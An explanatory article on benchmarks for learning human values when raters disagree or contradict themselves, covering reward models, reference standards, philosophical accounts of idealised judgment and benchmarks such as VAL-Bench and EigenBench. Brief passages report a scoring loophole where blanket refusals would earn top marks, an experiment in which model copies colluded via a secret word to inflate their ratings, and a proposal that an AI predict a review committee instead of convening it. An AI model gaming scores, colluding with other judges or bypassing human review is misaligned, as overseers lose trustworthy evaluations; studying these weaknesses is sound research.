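# Benchmarks for learning human values when people disagree or are inconsistent

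## What these benchmarks test and how human judgments conflict

Value learning is artificial intelligence research that aims to build systems that infer what people want, or what they think is right, from evidence, so that programmers don't have to write it down as rules. The evidence can be behaviour, as in inverse reinforcement learning, where an algorithm takes a record of someone's actions and infers the goals that would make those actions sensible. For chatbots, the evidence comes mostly from asking people to pick the better of two replies or rate how harmful a request is.

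A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring answers, and researchers use it to compare systems. It has four parts: items, raters, a reference standard and a scoring rule. An item is a single question or scenario. Suppose one item describes a friend who shows you the wedding dress she has already bought, which you think does not suit her. Is it better to (A) tell her so gently or (B) praise the dress? The raters are the people whose judgments the designers record. Suppose seven of ten raters choose A. The reference standard is the set of judgments, or the summary of them, that the designers treat as correct. They could keep only the majority label, A, or they could ask a system to match the 70–30 split. The scoring rule turns the gap between the system's output and the reference standard into a number.

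A system that assigns 95% probability to answer A gets full marks when scored against the majority label, but loses some when scored against the split in raters' answers. This choice of standard can determine which system scores higher on questions of value, where raters often disagree. It would make no difference on an arithmetic test, because competent raters give the same answer.

### From comparisons to scores

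The wedding-dress item is a pairwise comparison, a question about which of two options is better. Comparisons are popular because most people find it easier to say which of two things they prefer than to give each a mark out of a hundred. To train a chatbot on comparisons, a developer usually builds a reward model, which is a model trained on human judgments to give each option a numerical score. The developer then adjusts the chatbot until its replies score well.

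The usual link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write s(A) and s(B) for the two scores and d for the difference, s(A) − s(B). Then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If gentle honesty scores 2 and praise scores 1, d is 1, e^(−1) is about 0.37, and the chance of choosing A is 1/1.37, or 73%. A gap of 3 would make it 95%. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that adding a constant to every score does not change these probabilities, so scores of 12 and 11 also give 73%.

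Training uses the formula to infer scores from the recorded choices, searching for the scores that make those choices as probable as possible. For one pair on which seven of ten raters chose A, the best-fitting gap between the scores is the logarithm of 7/3, about 0.85. Training thus converts the share of votes into a difference in value.

That step is safe only under strong assumptions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, lists four: preferences never run in a circle, a single number captures them, only the difference between two scores matters, and it makes no difference who the rater was. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) sets out the usual reading, in which the probability describes a rater drawn at random from the population and the value of each reply is fixed. The formula therefore treats disagreement between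 people the same way as one person's wavering. When no set of scores fits the data exactly, Pukdee and colleagues prove that the procedure returns the closest fit the formula allows, with closeness weighted by how often each pair appears.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on the majority labels of MultiPref, a dataset in which four raters judge each pair of chatbot replies. The model gave its preferred reply an average winning probability of 0.79 when no rater had rejected the majority's choice and 0.80 when the raters had split. The scores alone therefore did not distinguish contested pairs from uncontested ones.

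### The forms of conflict

Human judgments conflict most plainly when people disagree with each other. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, someone asks a chatbot whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and one reader prefers a 356-word answer while another prefers a 53-word version. They found that raters preferred opposite replies in 39% of the pairs in the MultiPref dataset and 24% in HelpSteer2, leaving out pairs on which nobody felt strongly. Over three quarters of these disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or how to interpret a vague request. Raters can also disagree because they understand a word differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, observe that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. Two such raters may agree about everything in a reply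 and still rate it differently.

People also give different answers to the same question at different times. Ghafouri and colleagues found a rater who scored one exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. But giving different answers about different situations isn't inconsistent. The LessWrong essay *value learning in the absence of ground truth* describes a person who thinks it is fine to leave a party early, but not when the party is her sister's bachelorette party. A benchmark item that mentions only "a party" would make her look inconsistent even though she hasn't changed her mind.

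People may judge the same facts differently when they are presented differently. A patient may accept an operation with a 90% survival rate but refuse one with a 10% death rate. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate the harmfulness of requests, one rater gave 100 to a request for help in defeating a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another that Ghafouri and colleagues judged equivalent. Across three pairs they judged equivalent, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. The requests were not exact paraphrases, so a little of this variation may be reasonable, but a 100-point difference is hard to justify that way.

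The order in which people see cases can also change their judgments. In a pair of thought experiments, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it kills one ("Switch") or pushes a large man into its path ("Fat Man"). Most people approve of the first and disapprove of the second. But people who have just judged Fat Man tend to disapprove of Switch too, according to earlier research cited by Troop and Lagnado (2025) in *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making*. In their own five studies, 1,023 participants, nearly all of them laypeople, judged pairs of life-or-death legal cases. Order affected verdicts on only one case in each pair. Some of those verdicts moved away from the preceding one, which a wish to look consistent would not explain. Shuffling a benchmark's items may therefore change the human judgments used as its reference standard.

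A circular choice is one in which a person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It need not come from confusion. Take three flats:

| Flat | Rent | Size | Commute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | lowest | middle | longest |
| B | middle | smallest | shortest |
| C | highest | largest | middle |

Suppose three flats, A, B and C, differ in rent, size and commute. Someone who always picks the flat that is better on more of these will choose A over B (rent and size), B over C (rent and commute) and C over A (size and commute). *Transitivity in health utility measurement* describes an experiment with economics students that used the same design, with risk of death, years of life and days of migraine as the three attributes. The Bradley-Terry formula cannot represent this cycle because it gives each option a single score, so if A scores above B and B above C, A must score above C. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*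 (2026) gives this as a reason for replacing the single score with a list of numbers for each reply.

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, found some circularity in 15,001 decisive votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two language models. The circular part made up 4.2% of the pattern of preferences between models, compared with about 2.5% expected by chance. However, the votes pool many people and prompts, and pooled preferences can be circular even when no individual's preferences are. Truly circular preferences are relatively rare in individuals, according to *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals*.

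What people say they would do can differ from what they do. *What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues, 2012) tested this by letting people give up any part of £20 to spare a stranger painful electric shocks. Those who only imagined the situation said they would keep £1.53 on average, while those who had the money and believed the shocks were real kept £12.52. These were separate groups of 26 and 20 people, and the imagined version was a short written scenario with little context. When a second study added context, imagined choices moved towards the real ones. The gap is therefore partly an effect of how little the question described, which is a concern for benchmarks whose items are only two sentences long.

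Economists distinguish stated preferences, which are what people say they want, from revealed preferences, which are what their behaviour implies they want. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the two among 806 Twitter users. The platform's ranking algorithm chose posts by predicting what users would click, share or linger over. Users rated its selection slightly higher overall than a chronological feed, but rated its political posts lower.

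The last form is one person's indecision between values they hold. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes someone choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. A smaller version is the choice between a job one loves and a job near an ageing parent. The person may prefer neither option and yet not regard them as equal, which the paper calls a preferential gap. A small pay rise in one job would settle a true tie but may not settle this choice. A forced choice between A and B cannot record the gap, so the person's answer looks the same as any other.

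### Conflict and careless error

A rater who misreads the instructions or clicks the wrong button also produces an answer that conflicts with the rest. Such an answer doesn't reflect the rater's values, so a benchmark designer would want to remove it, but it is hard to find. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) defines an error as a label given for an invalid reason, whereas people may label an item differently for valid reasons. Four raters judged whether one sentence follows from another in 500 items and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. A month or more later, they reviewed all the explanations, including their own, without names attached. The researchers counted a label as an error if everyone who had given it now rejected their own explanation. By that test, 188 of the 500 items contained an error.

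Even this procedure leaves some doubt, because the raters had already read one another's arguments, and a person who drops an earlier answer may have been persuaded by them. Whether one sentence follows from another is also a fairly uncontroversial kind of question, whereas there is no agreed list of valid reasons in the wedding dress case.

Most datasets record only the raters' choices, and different causes can produce the same choices. Suppose 55 of 100 raters prefer gentle honesty to praise. Xing's model treats their tendency to choose gentle honesty as the real difference in value multiplied by the raters' attention, plus any habit unrelated to value, such as picking whatever comes first. The model gives 55% if the difference is 0.2 and raters are fully attentive, if the difference is 2 but raters skim and their attention falls to a tenth, or if there is no difference but gentle honesty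 comes first and raters slightly favour the first option. Another ten thousand votes would make the 55% estimate more precise but wouldn't rule out any of these explanations.

Repeating the questions helps, but less than one might hope. In a commentary on an earlier brain-imaging study, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) reanalyzed the choices of 30 people who had each seen ten pairs of gambles 20 times. The original researchers had used a simple index and classified 18 of the 30 as intransitive, meaning circular in their choices. Variable answers can come from shifting preferences reported faithfully or from fixed preferences reported with errors. Brown and colleagues tested explicit models of both kinds and found that only seven people fitted a model that allowed circular preferences. Fourteen fitted a transitive model, and nine could not be classified even after 200 choices each.

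Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many recorded answers are not preferences at all. They examined 44 cases in which a rater gave clearly different scores to the same exchange, and classed 25 as "non-attitudes", answers from people with no real opinion to report. Inattention could also explain the different scores. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, since a person can pass a check and lose focus three items later. How designers handle inconsistency matters whatever its cause. Removing the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of the requests, because those raters were also more lenient. A designer who treats inconsistency as error and removes these raters therefore also changes the values in the test.

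Anyone who builds or relies on such a benchmark faces three questions. What should systems be scored against when human judgments conflict and some of the conflict may be error? Can a few hundred items and a handful of raters show that a system has learned the values, rather than passed for some other reason? And how can researchers fairly compare methods that need different input from people? For example, one method may use thousands of ready-made comparisons, while another selects a few questions whose answers may not be in a fixed dataset.

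## Which judgments should count as correct

In the wedding-dress example, seven of the ten raters preferred gentle honesty and three preferred praise. The benchmark's designer must still decide which output gets full marks, and that depends on what the benchmark is for. Published work often skips this step. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) annotated 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define "values" and use preferences as a stand-in.

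A designer can build the reference standard from answers people have already given. This is easy, but it counts answers as correct even when people misread the question or rushed. The designer can instead score against the answers people would give if they thought for longer, argued with others or knew more, but can't simply look those answers up.

### Standards built from recorded answers

The majority label reduces the ten answers to one, A, which is convenient because a system usually has to do one thing. Voting also cancels careless errors, provided that the question has a right answer and raters err independently. For example, if each of nine raters has a 70% chance of being right, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But the minority may not be in error. If three raters simply care more about the friend's feelings than the other seven do, the majority label discards a value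 that three in ten raters hold. A system could then get a perfect score by siding with the majority on every item, even if it never gave an answer the minority would accept.

A distributional standard keeps the 70–30 split. One common score is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the gaps between the predicted and actual shares for each answer. A system that predicts 95–5 is off by 0.25 on each of the two answers, so its distance is 0.25. A perfect match has a distance of 0. This standard counts the minority's answers, including any mistakes, so if one of the three votes for praise was a slip, the top score goes to a system that predicts the slip as well. A split is also a poor guide to action, because the friend with the dress will hear only one reply. A system that praised the dress to a random 30% of the people who asked would match the raters perfectly, but its reply to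 each person would be arbitrary. The standard is therefore better suited to systems that forecast opinion than to systems that give advice.

Scoring against a named subgroup can change which answer counts as correct. Suppose five of the ten raters come from one country and all choose A, while the other five come from a second country, where two choose A and three choose B. The overall majority is A, but the second country's majority is B. A designer might have good reason to use one group's answers, for instance because its members will use the system or know more about the situation, but that reason has to come from outside the data. The second country's majority is also narrow enough that one rater switching from B to A would reverse it.

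The designer could also score each prediction against the answer of the individual rater whose judgment is being predicted. This suits a personal assistant, and it removes disagreement between people from the score. It doesn't resolve conflicts within one person, since someone who answers A in March and B in May has given two answers to score against. It also doesn't settle what the assistant should do when a decision affects several people, such as the friend and the bride, who may have clear, stable and conflicting views of what honesty requires.

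### What to do with disagreement, and whose disagreement

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of work available up to 14 October 2026, separates the choice of what a model should do when people disagree from the choice of whose judgments define success. People arguing about these standards often conflate the two.

When people disagree about whether a city should expand its car-free streets, a model could respond in three ways. In Overton pluralism, it covers the views people hold, such as expanding broadly, expanding with exemptions, or keeping the present access. In steerable pluralism, it answers from a stated view, such as giving priority to people with limited mobility. In distributional pluralism, it gives each answer as often as people hold it, say 50%, 30% and 20% of the time.

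Each aim needs its own test. To test how well a model covers people's views, Wu and Bodhwani define coverage as the fraction of human-supported views that the model mentions, and validity as the fraction of the model's views that people support. If people support three positions on car-free streets, a model that lists two of them and invents another scores two thirds on both measures. Without the validity measure, a model could raise its score by listing every opinion it can generate.

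A model follows a stated view correctly if the instruction moves its answers closer to those of the people named. Suppose that people with limited mobility split 20–50–30 over the three options, and that the model's default answer is 50–30–20, a distance of 0.3 from the group. When told to answer as that group would, the model shifts to 0–90–10, and the distance grows to 0.4. The instruction changed the model's answers substantially, but they now exaggerate the group's preference for the second option.

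One weakness of matching shares is that a model can score well while missing an answer entirely. If members of a group choose three answers in the proportions 70–20–10 and a model predicts 70–30–0, the distance is only 0.1, even though the model predicts that nobody will give an answer that one person in ten chooses. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend a separate check for missing answers. They also warn that a model can match a whole population while getting every subgroup wrong.

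On whose judgments count, they distinguish a whole population, a country or region, and a subgroup. They collected 70 works and found 29 that specified both an aim and an observed group of people. Some of the 29 appear more than once in this count:

| Aim | Whole population | Country or region | Subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover the views | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Follow a stated view | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Match the shares | 3 | 10 | 5 |

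The zeros partly reflect the survey's search rules, so they don't prove that nobody has tried. But no work that met its criteria tested whether a model covers the range of views within a particular country or subgroup, where a dominant national opinion could most easily hide the others.

Wu and Bodhwani treat individual users as a related but separate problem, because predicting one person's preferences well does not show that a system represents a population's disagreement. Their scheme also requires evidence from people's actual answers. It makes a claim about a benchmark precise, but it can't establish whether those answers were right or whether people would stand by them.

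### Answers people would give after reflection

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls gives the best-known account of how a person might improve their own moral judgments. He begins with considered judgments, the ones a person makes confidently, calmly and with nothing to gain. The person looks for principles that would explain these judgments, finds cases where the principles and judgments conflict, and revises whichever seems less secure. When the two fit together, the person has reached reflective equilibrium.

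A rater might choose to praise the dress but also believe that friends shouldn't lie to each other. She could change her answer, or she could narrow the principle to forbid lies only when the friend can still act on the truth. The narrower principle would allow the praise, because this friend has already bought the dress. But she would then have to test it on other cases, such as a friend who has just published a bad novel. If it permits lies there that she finds shabby, she would have to revise further.

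A benchmark that used a rater's final answer after reflection would filter out much of the haste and inattention, but it might not filter out disagreement. Two careful people who start from different convictions can reach different reflective equilibria, and someone with consistent prejudices may reach one without losing any of them. Rawls doubted that anyone ever fully reaches reflective equilibrium, so the designer has no clear point at which to treat an answer as final. Using the most recent answer is a poor substitute, because a rater who changes her mind after a month may have reflected or may only have been tired the second time.

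When people deliberate as a group, they can correct one another's facts and point out consequences that one person would miss. But they may also converge because a confident member wore the others down, and the final verdict looks the same either way. Wu and Bodhwani add that broad agreement may be valuable even if it doesn't preserve the disagreement that preceded it. A designer who adopts a group's verdict measures what people can agree to, but some of them may still privately disagree.

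In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth analysed moral statements as claims about how an ideal observer would react. This observer knows all the non-moral facts and can imagine them vividly. The observer is also impartial, dispassionate and consistent, but otherwise a normal human being. On this account, lying about the dress is wrong if the ideal observer would disapprove of it.

Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that what is good for you is what a fully informed version of you, considering your actual situation, would want you to want. An essay that the LessWrong user crazy88 co-wrote explains why the theory uses the informed self's advice instead of your current desires or the informed self's desires for itself. Your current desires can rest on ignorance, as when you reach for a glass of bleach thinking it is water. The informed self's desires for itself can also differ from what is good for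 you. For example, it may be good for you to look up when a film starts, but your informed self already knows and has no desire to look it up.

David Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) argues that the approach is unworkable. crazy88 and a co-author identify four objections in his case. One is that a person's outlook changes over time, so there are many informed selves, one for each moment, and they may disagree. Picking one of them looks arbitrary, and combining them requires a rule for trading one self's wishes against another's, which is the same problem that conflicting raters pose.

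Sobel also questions how anyone could become fully informed about possible lives. He holds that a person can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one, such as a nun's, may spoil the capacity to experience another, such as a gambler's, without bias. The best remedy he can find is for the ideal self to live each life in turn, forgetting it before the next, and to recover all the memories at the end. But remembering the nun's life with a gambler's memories may be nothing like having lived it, so the final comparison may be unreliable. The procedure might also drive the ideal self mad. His last objection is that a self used to such perfection might conclude that the ordinary person, with his limited life, would be better off dead, much as we might recoil from the prospect of severe brain damage.

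In reply, the essay proposes replacing the single adviser with a parliament. Simulated versions of a person, developed from different starting times and along different paths, would vote and bargain over what to recommend. This offers a way to combine the voices without amnesia, though the essay concedes that the "better off dead" objection keeps much of its force. The parliament's members would also have to be chosen, and if most of the possible selves are mad, a random selection could produce a mad majority.

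Shemmer (2011) argues in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* that my informed self can't reasonably want me to have a desire that I could not rationally acquire, so its advice depends on what it could reliably convey to me. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* argues that versions of the theory based on informed preferences are more plausible than their critics allow, but accepts that they face serious conceptual and practical difficulties.

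The first difficulty for a benchmark is turning the idea of a wise, well-informed judgment into a procedure. A comment under the LessWrong essay compares the idea to advising the programmer of a chess computer to have it make "good moves", where a good move is a wise and well-informed one. The advice is true but useless without a way to find such moves. The essay helps a little by distinguishing a definition of a person's good, which has to work in every case, from a method for estimating it, which only has to be accurate enough. A designer might estimate informed judgment by giving raters the relevant facts and time to think. Their answers would be better than hurried clicks, but nobody knows how far they would be from the ideal self's.

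### Whether most people could get the answer wrong

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. On this view, a benchmark's answer key could be correct even if most people disagreed with it, just as in arithmetic. Many societies accepted slavery, for example, and a realist can say that the majority in them was mistaken. Agreement among raters is then evidence of the truth, but it can be misleading. Accepting realism doesn't give a benchmark designer the correct answers, however. If she overrules the raters, she is relying on her own judgment, which is also fallible evidence.

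Anti-realists deny that independent moral truths exist, and some of their views come close to implying that the majority can't be wrong. If "lying is wrong" only reports the speaker's own attitude, the correct answer for each rater depends on that rater's attitude, and raters can be wrong only by misreporting it. If, as error theorists think, no moral claim is true, a question about what is right has no correct answer, though a question about what people value still does.

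Other anti-realists can readily accept that the majority is sometimes wrong. If moral truth depends on the attitudes people would have under ideal conditions, most people could easily be wrong, because they aren't in those conditions. Firth's theory goes further by using the same ideal observer for everyone. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) argues that the theory can therefore explain real moral disagreement, because when one person calls the lie about the dress wrong and another denies it, they are making opposite claims about the same observer's reaction. Expressivists, who think moral statements express attitudes rather than describe facts, can also call the majority wrong, and in doing so they express an attitude opposed to the majority's.

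A benchmark designer doesn't need to be a moral realist to allow that the majority label may be incorrect. Someone who defines moral truth by ideal reflection can allow it too. Only the realist can accept that everyone might still be wrong after perfect reflection, but no benchmark could detect this difference between the two views.

In practice, it matters more whether an item is about what is right or about what people value. All ten raters might give the wrong answer to "Is it wrong to praise the dress?" But "What do these ten people value?" is about the raters themselves, so an answer that none of them would accept under any conditions is hard to defend.

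### Steiner's argument and his exchange with Bridgers

Even the question about the raters may have no single answer, according to Charlie Steiner, who writes about AI alignment. In *Goodhart*, the last essay in a series, he argues that researchers should work out how to learn values without assuming that people have a set of "True Values" to discover. A person is a physical system, and to say what that person wants, an observer must choose how to model them, including what to do when they say different things on different days. Several models may fit everything the person has ever done and still imply different wants. Steiner thinks this would be true even if we knew the exact state of the person's brain. In his view, several models can be acceptable at once because there is no hidden fact that they are all trying to match.

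The series takes its name from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops tracking what we care about once someone optimises for it. People usually describe this as a gap between a proxy and the true target. Without a true target, Steiner says, we can only compare one set of inferred values with another. A system can still go wrong, for example by modelling people in a way they would object to or by settling a clash between models in a way they dislike.

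One could object that the difficulty of finding a person's true values doesn't show that there are none. Steiner's argument is strongest against assuming that such values exist and then grading systems by their distance from them. He also accepts that the usual picture works on easy problems. This suggests that designers can use ordinary answer keys for items where, unlike in the wedding dress example, every reasonable way of interpreting people gives the same answer. They can mark systems right or wrong on those items without deciding whether true values exist.

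In December 2024, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues posted an argument for combining human and AI judgments when supervising AI systems. They described humans as "definitionally accurate" about human values. Steiner objected in the comments that people answer differently in different contexts and sometimes disagree with their own answers when asked about them.

Bridgers and colleagues replied that they had meant a weaker claim. People can be wrong about their own values when they are rushed, badly informed or poorly questioned, but an action that no human would endorse even under the best conditions can't be in line with human values. They suggested better ways of asking people about their values, such as having carefully chosen people deliberate over a series of questions. An AI would turn the answers into a draft constitution, a written set of principles for it to follow, and show what the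 draft implied in particular situations. The people would criticise the draft, and the AI could point out where their criticisms contradicted what they had said before.

Steiner thought this would fail as a main strategy. People are not very consistent even in neutral settings, and their conclusions depend on arbitrary things such as what they happened to read. Someone might also regard snap judgments as an important part of being human, so a procedure that removes them would not be impartial. He would rather have an AI learn a notion of human values that is robust to inconsistency and disagreement. He added that a committee reviewing an AI's plans is a physical system, so a sufficiently good AI could predict the committee's verdict and act on the prediction without convening it. He thought this would also make the process less open to manipulation.

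Bridgers and colleagues replied by asking how anyone would know that the AI had learned such a notion and that its predictions were accurate. They saw no way to find out without some form of human input. They accepted that people might provide less input once a system had passed such a check, but thought people would still need to provide some, because values change and a system might behave differently once it was in use.

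Each side has found a gap in the other's position. Testing Steiner's predicted committee requires convening real committees on a sample of cases and comparing the results, so his method still needs human judgments as a reference standard. But a perfect match would show only that the AI can predict that committee, not that the committee had the right members or met under the right conditions, which was Steiner's original concern. The experiments that the DeepMind group later published in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) don't resolve this, because they concern fact-checking, where a reviewer's verdict can be compared with the facts.

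### Two benchmarks without a human answer key

Some designers have responded by dropping the human answer key. In *VAL-Bench*, Gupta, O'Shea and Barez (2025) test whether a model keeps the same position when paired prompts push it in opposite directions. They used a language model to turn Wikipedia passages about controversies into 114,745 pairs of prompts. One prompt might ask a model to explain why it believes that sweatshops harm workers overall, and the other why it believes that they are a necessary and even beneficial stage of development. A second language model reads both replies and rates their agreement from −2 to 2. The benchmark rescales the average rating linearly to a score from 0 to 100.

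If the model refuses only one prompt of a pair, the pair gets 0, the middle of the scale. If it refuses both, the pair gets 2, the same score as full agreement, so a model that refused everything would score 100.

Claude Haiku 3.5 scored highest of the chat models, at 68.8. It refused both prompts in 15% of pairs and one prompt in another 30%, but these refusals did not raise its score, since going by the published figures it averaged about 71 on the pairs where it answered both prompts. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 68.3 with far fewer refusals, although in nearly a quarter of its replies it said it lacked the information to answer. GPT-4.1 hardly ever refused and scored 22.8. A model trained only to predict text scored 7.4.

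These numbers measure how well a model resists a leading question. This matters because a person who asks for advice on sweatshops shouldn't get opposite views depending on how they phrase the request. But a model might score low either because it has no stable position or because it treats "explain why you believe" as a request for the best case for one side. A high score doesn't show that the position is a good one, since a model that consistently defended slavery would also score high. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that a model can score high with values that many people find undesirable.

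*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) has language models judge one another. The designer writes a constitution, here a list of criteria for a trait such as kindness, and supplies everyday questions, mostly from Reddit. Two models answer a question without being told what the test is about. A third model, which is not told who wrote the answers, reads them along with the constitution and picks the better one or declares a tie. It judges each pair in both orders, and if it picks a different answer when the order changes, the result counts as a tie.

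An extended Bradley-Terry model then converts the comparisons into a table of trust. Each row lists one judge's trust in every model and sums to 1. A model's final score is the average of the judges' trust in it, weighted by each judge's own final score: t_j = Σ_i t_i T_ij, where T_ij is judge i's trust in model j and t_j is model j's score.

The definition is circular but has a definite solution. Suppose there are only two models. The first gives 0.6 of its trust to itself and 0.4 to the second, and the second gives 0.3 to the first and 0.7 to itself. A plain average would give them weights of 0.45 and 0.55. The weighted rule gives 0.43 and 0.57, because the second model has the higher weight and so its trust scores count for more.

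This weighting assumes that a model which displays a trait is also a better judge of it. Chang and colleagues admit that this probably depends on the trait, since kind models may be better at recognising kindness while plain-spoken ones may be no better than others at recognising plain speaking. They offer two checks on the method as a whole.

For one of them, seven people, some of whom wrote the paper, compared the models' answers on kindness. The average distance between two people's trust scores was 0.3133, and between a person's and a model's it was 0.3130. The paper concludes that models approximate human judgments about as closely as humans approximate each other. However, the published formula for the human average includes each person's distance from themselves, which is zero. Without those zeros, the human average rises to about 0.37. The people then differ more from one another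 than from the models, which would be expected if the models' judgments fall in the middle of the human ones. Results from seven people and one trait are limited support for replacing human judges, and a model whose judgments fall in the middle may not represent the view of anyone in the disagreement.

The other check used GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions with known answers. Fifteen models judged each other's answers without seeing the correct ones, and the resulting ranking put 93 of the 105 pairs of models in the right order. This is an impressive result, but science questions favour the method because strong models tend to agree on them by finding the same correct answer. Models might agree about kindness because they were trained on similar text and in similar ways, and the calculation would give that agreement just as much credit.

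The choice of judges also matters somewhat. Grok 4's kindness rating, on a scale like the one used for chess players, fell from 1501 to 1478 when two Claude models joined the judges. Chang and colleagues also tried to rig the ratings by telling copies of one model to put a secret word in their answers and to favour answers that contained it. The copies' ratings rose quickly as the number of copies grew.

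EigenBench therefore measures how well a model's answers fit a written description, as judged by a particular group of models. People still choose the description, and language models helped write the ones in the paper. Both benchmarks also relied on people for validation. Gupta and colleagues compared their judging model with 200 human annotations. For pairs constructed to agree completely, the model gave an average score of 82, while the humans gave 99. The question that Bridgers and colleagues put to Steiner still applies when the answer key doesn't come from people.

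### Verdicts and reasons

A system can match any of these reference standards even if it cannot reason about the cases. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) compares moral benchmarks to a mathematics test scored against the answers people usually give. Many people believe that division always makes a number smaller. A system that predicted their answers perfectly would repeat that mistake, so we would not call it good at mathematics.

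How much this objection matters depends on the benchmark's purpose. Predicting people's answers, including their mistakes, is a large part of learning what a group values. But it isn't enough for building a moral adviser, which will meet situations that no rater has judged and must notice what matters in them.

Kilov and colleagues tried to test that ability directly. They asked six language models and a group of lay people to identify the morally relevant features of a scenario, weigh them, give reasons, reach a conclusion and say what else they would need to know. About 590 other people then compared the responses in pairs. On 12 scenarios from published research, the models did as well as the lay people or better at every step. GPT-4o had about a 58% chance of beating the human response at identifying relevant features, the highest of the six models. On 12 new scenarios, written to bury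 the relevant details among irrelevant ones, three of the models were significantly worse than the lay people at identifying those features, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chance of beating the human response fell to 41%.

The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the result is weak evidence about current systems. It is better evidence about test design, because whoever answers a scenario that includes only the morally relevant details doesn't have to pick them out, which is part of the reasoning. The first set of scenarios may also have appeared in the models' training data, which could account for some of the drop.

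The experiments did not settle which judgments should count as correct, because "better reasoning" here means the reasoning that lay assessors preferred. On average, about 73% of the assessors agreed with the majority on each comparison. In the second experiment, they rated the responses of professional moral philosophers no higher than those of lay people. The philosophers may have reasoned no better about everyday dilemmas, or the assessors may have failed to recognize better reasoning. Finding out which would require a standard for good moral reasoning that did not come from the assessors.

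## What can be proved about inferring and combining values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't reveal a person's values, even to an observer who knows how the person would act in every situation. This is a problem for a designer who distrusts raters' opinions and wants to build the answer key by inferring people's values from what they do, as inverse reinforcement learning does.

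### One person's behaviour fits any set of values

The model splits a person into two parts. The reward, R, gives a number to each action in each situation and represents what the person wants. The planner, p, represents how the person turns wants into actions, including every bias and mistake. Together they produce the policy, p(R) = π, which specifies what the person would do in each situation. An observer who knows π has to infer R from it.

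Suppose Nina always praises clothes that her friends have already bought, whatever she thinks of them. She may be a rational person who wants her friends to be happy. Or she may want them to be miserable, but be so bad at planning that she always picks the worst action for achieving this. Reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the policy unchanged, just as two minus signs cancel. A third possibility is that she wants nothing and praises clothes by reflex. All three accounts predict the same behaviour in every situation, so we can't tell them apart by watching Nina for longer.

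Any reward is consistent with Nina's behaviour, even one for collecting spoons, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always produces her policy. Armstrong and Mindermann call this proof trivial, but they combine it with an earlier theorem to show a serious consequence for a system that acts on Nina's behalf. Whatever the system does, some reward consistent with her behaviour would make its loss at least half of the worst possible loss.

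### Why the simplest explanation doesn't settle it

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward. Any such program can compute the policy π by applying the planner to the reward, and a few more lines can turn π into an absurd explanation. One absurd explanation combines a reward that is always zero with a planner that produces π regardless of the reward. Another gives a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else, and its planner takes the largest immediate reward. These explanations are therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest one that fits. Reversing both the planner and the reward also adds very little length, so the explanation that Nina is kind and the explanation that she is a failed tormentor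 are about equally simple.

This part is a proof, provided the programming language can express such basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but do not prove, that the explanation most people would find sensible is considerably longer than the absurd ones. A sensible explanation has to include the strength of every bias, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate or wine. It also has to specify what counts as irrational, although cultures disagree about this and individuals change their minds.

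Critics reply that human behaviour is complicated, so a sensible explanation could be long and still be the shortest way to generate it. The absurd explanations would then be slightly longer, because they have to contain the policy. Critics also say that the argument would count against using simplicity in physics, since a physicist could move all the content of the laws of nature into the universe's starting conditions. Yet simplicity seems to work well in physics.

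These objections weaken the conjecture but don't remove the problem of the reversed explanation. The explanation in which Nina is kind might be a few symbols shorter than the reversed one, but a difference that small can depend on the programming language, so it is a poor basis for deciding whether she likes her friends. The comparison with physics is also imperfect, because any explanation that predicts Nina's behaviour is good enough for forecasting, but helping her requires knowing which part of the explanation describes what she wants.

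Inferring people's values from what they say about themselves also requires assumptions, because speaking is a form of behaviour. Someone who says "if I were more rational, I'd be exercising instead of watching television" appears to be separating her values from her mistakes, but the observer has to assume that she is sincere and knows her own mind.

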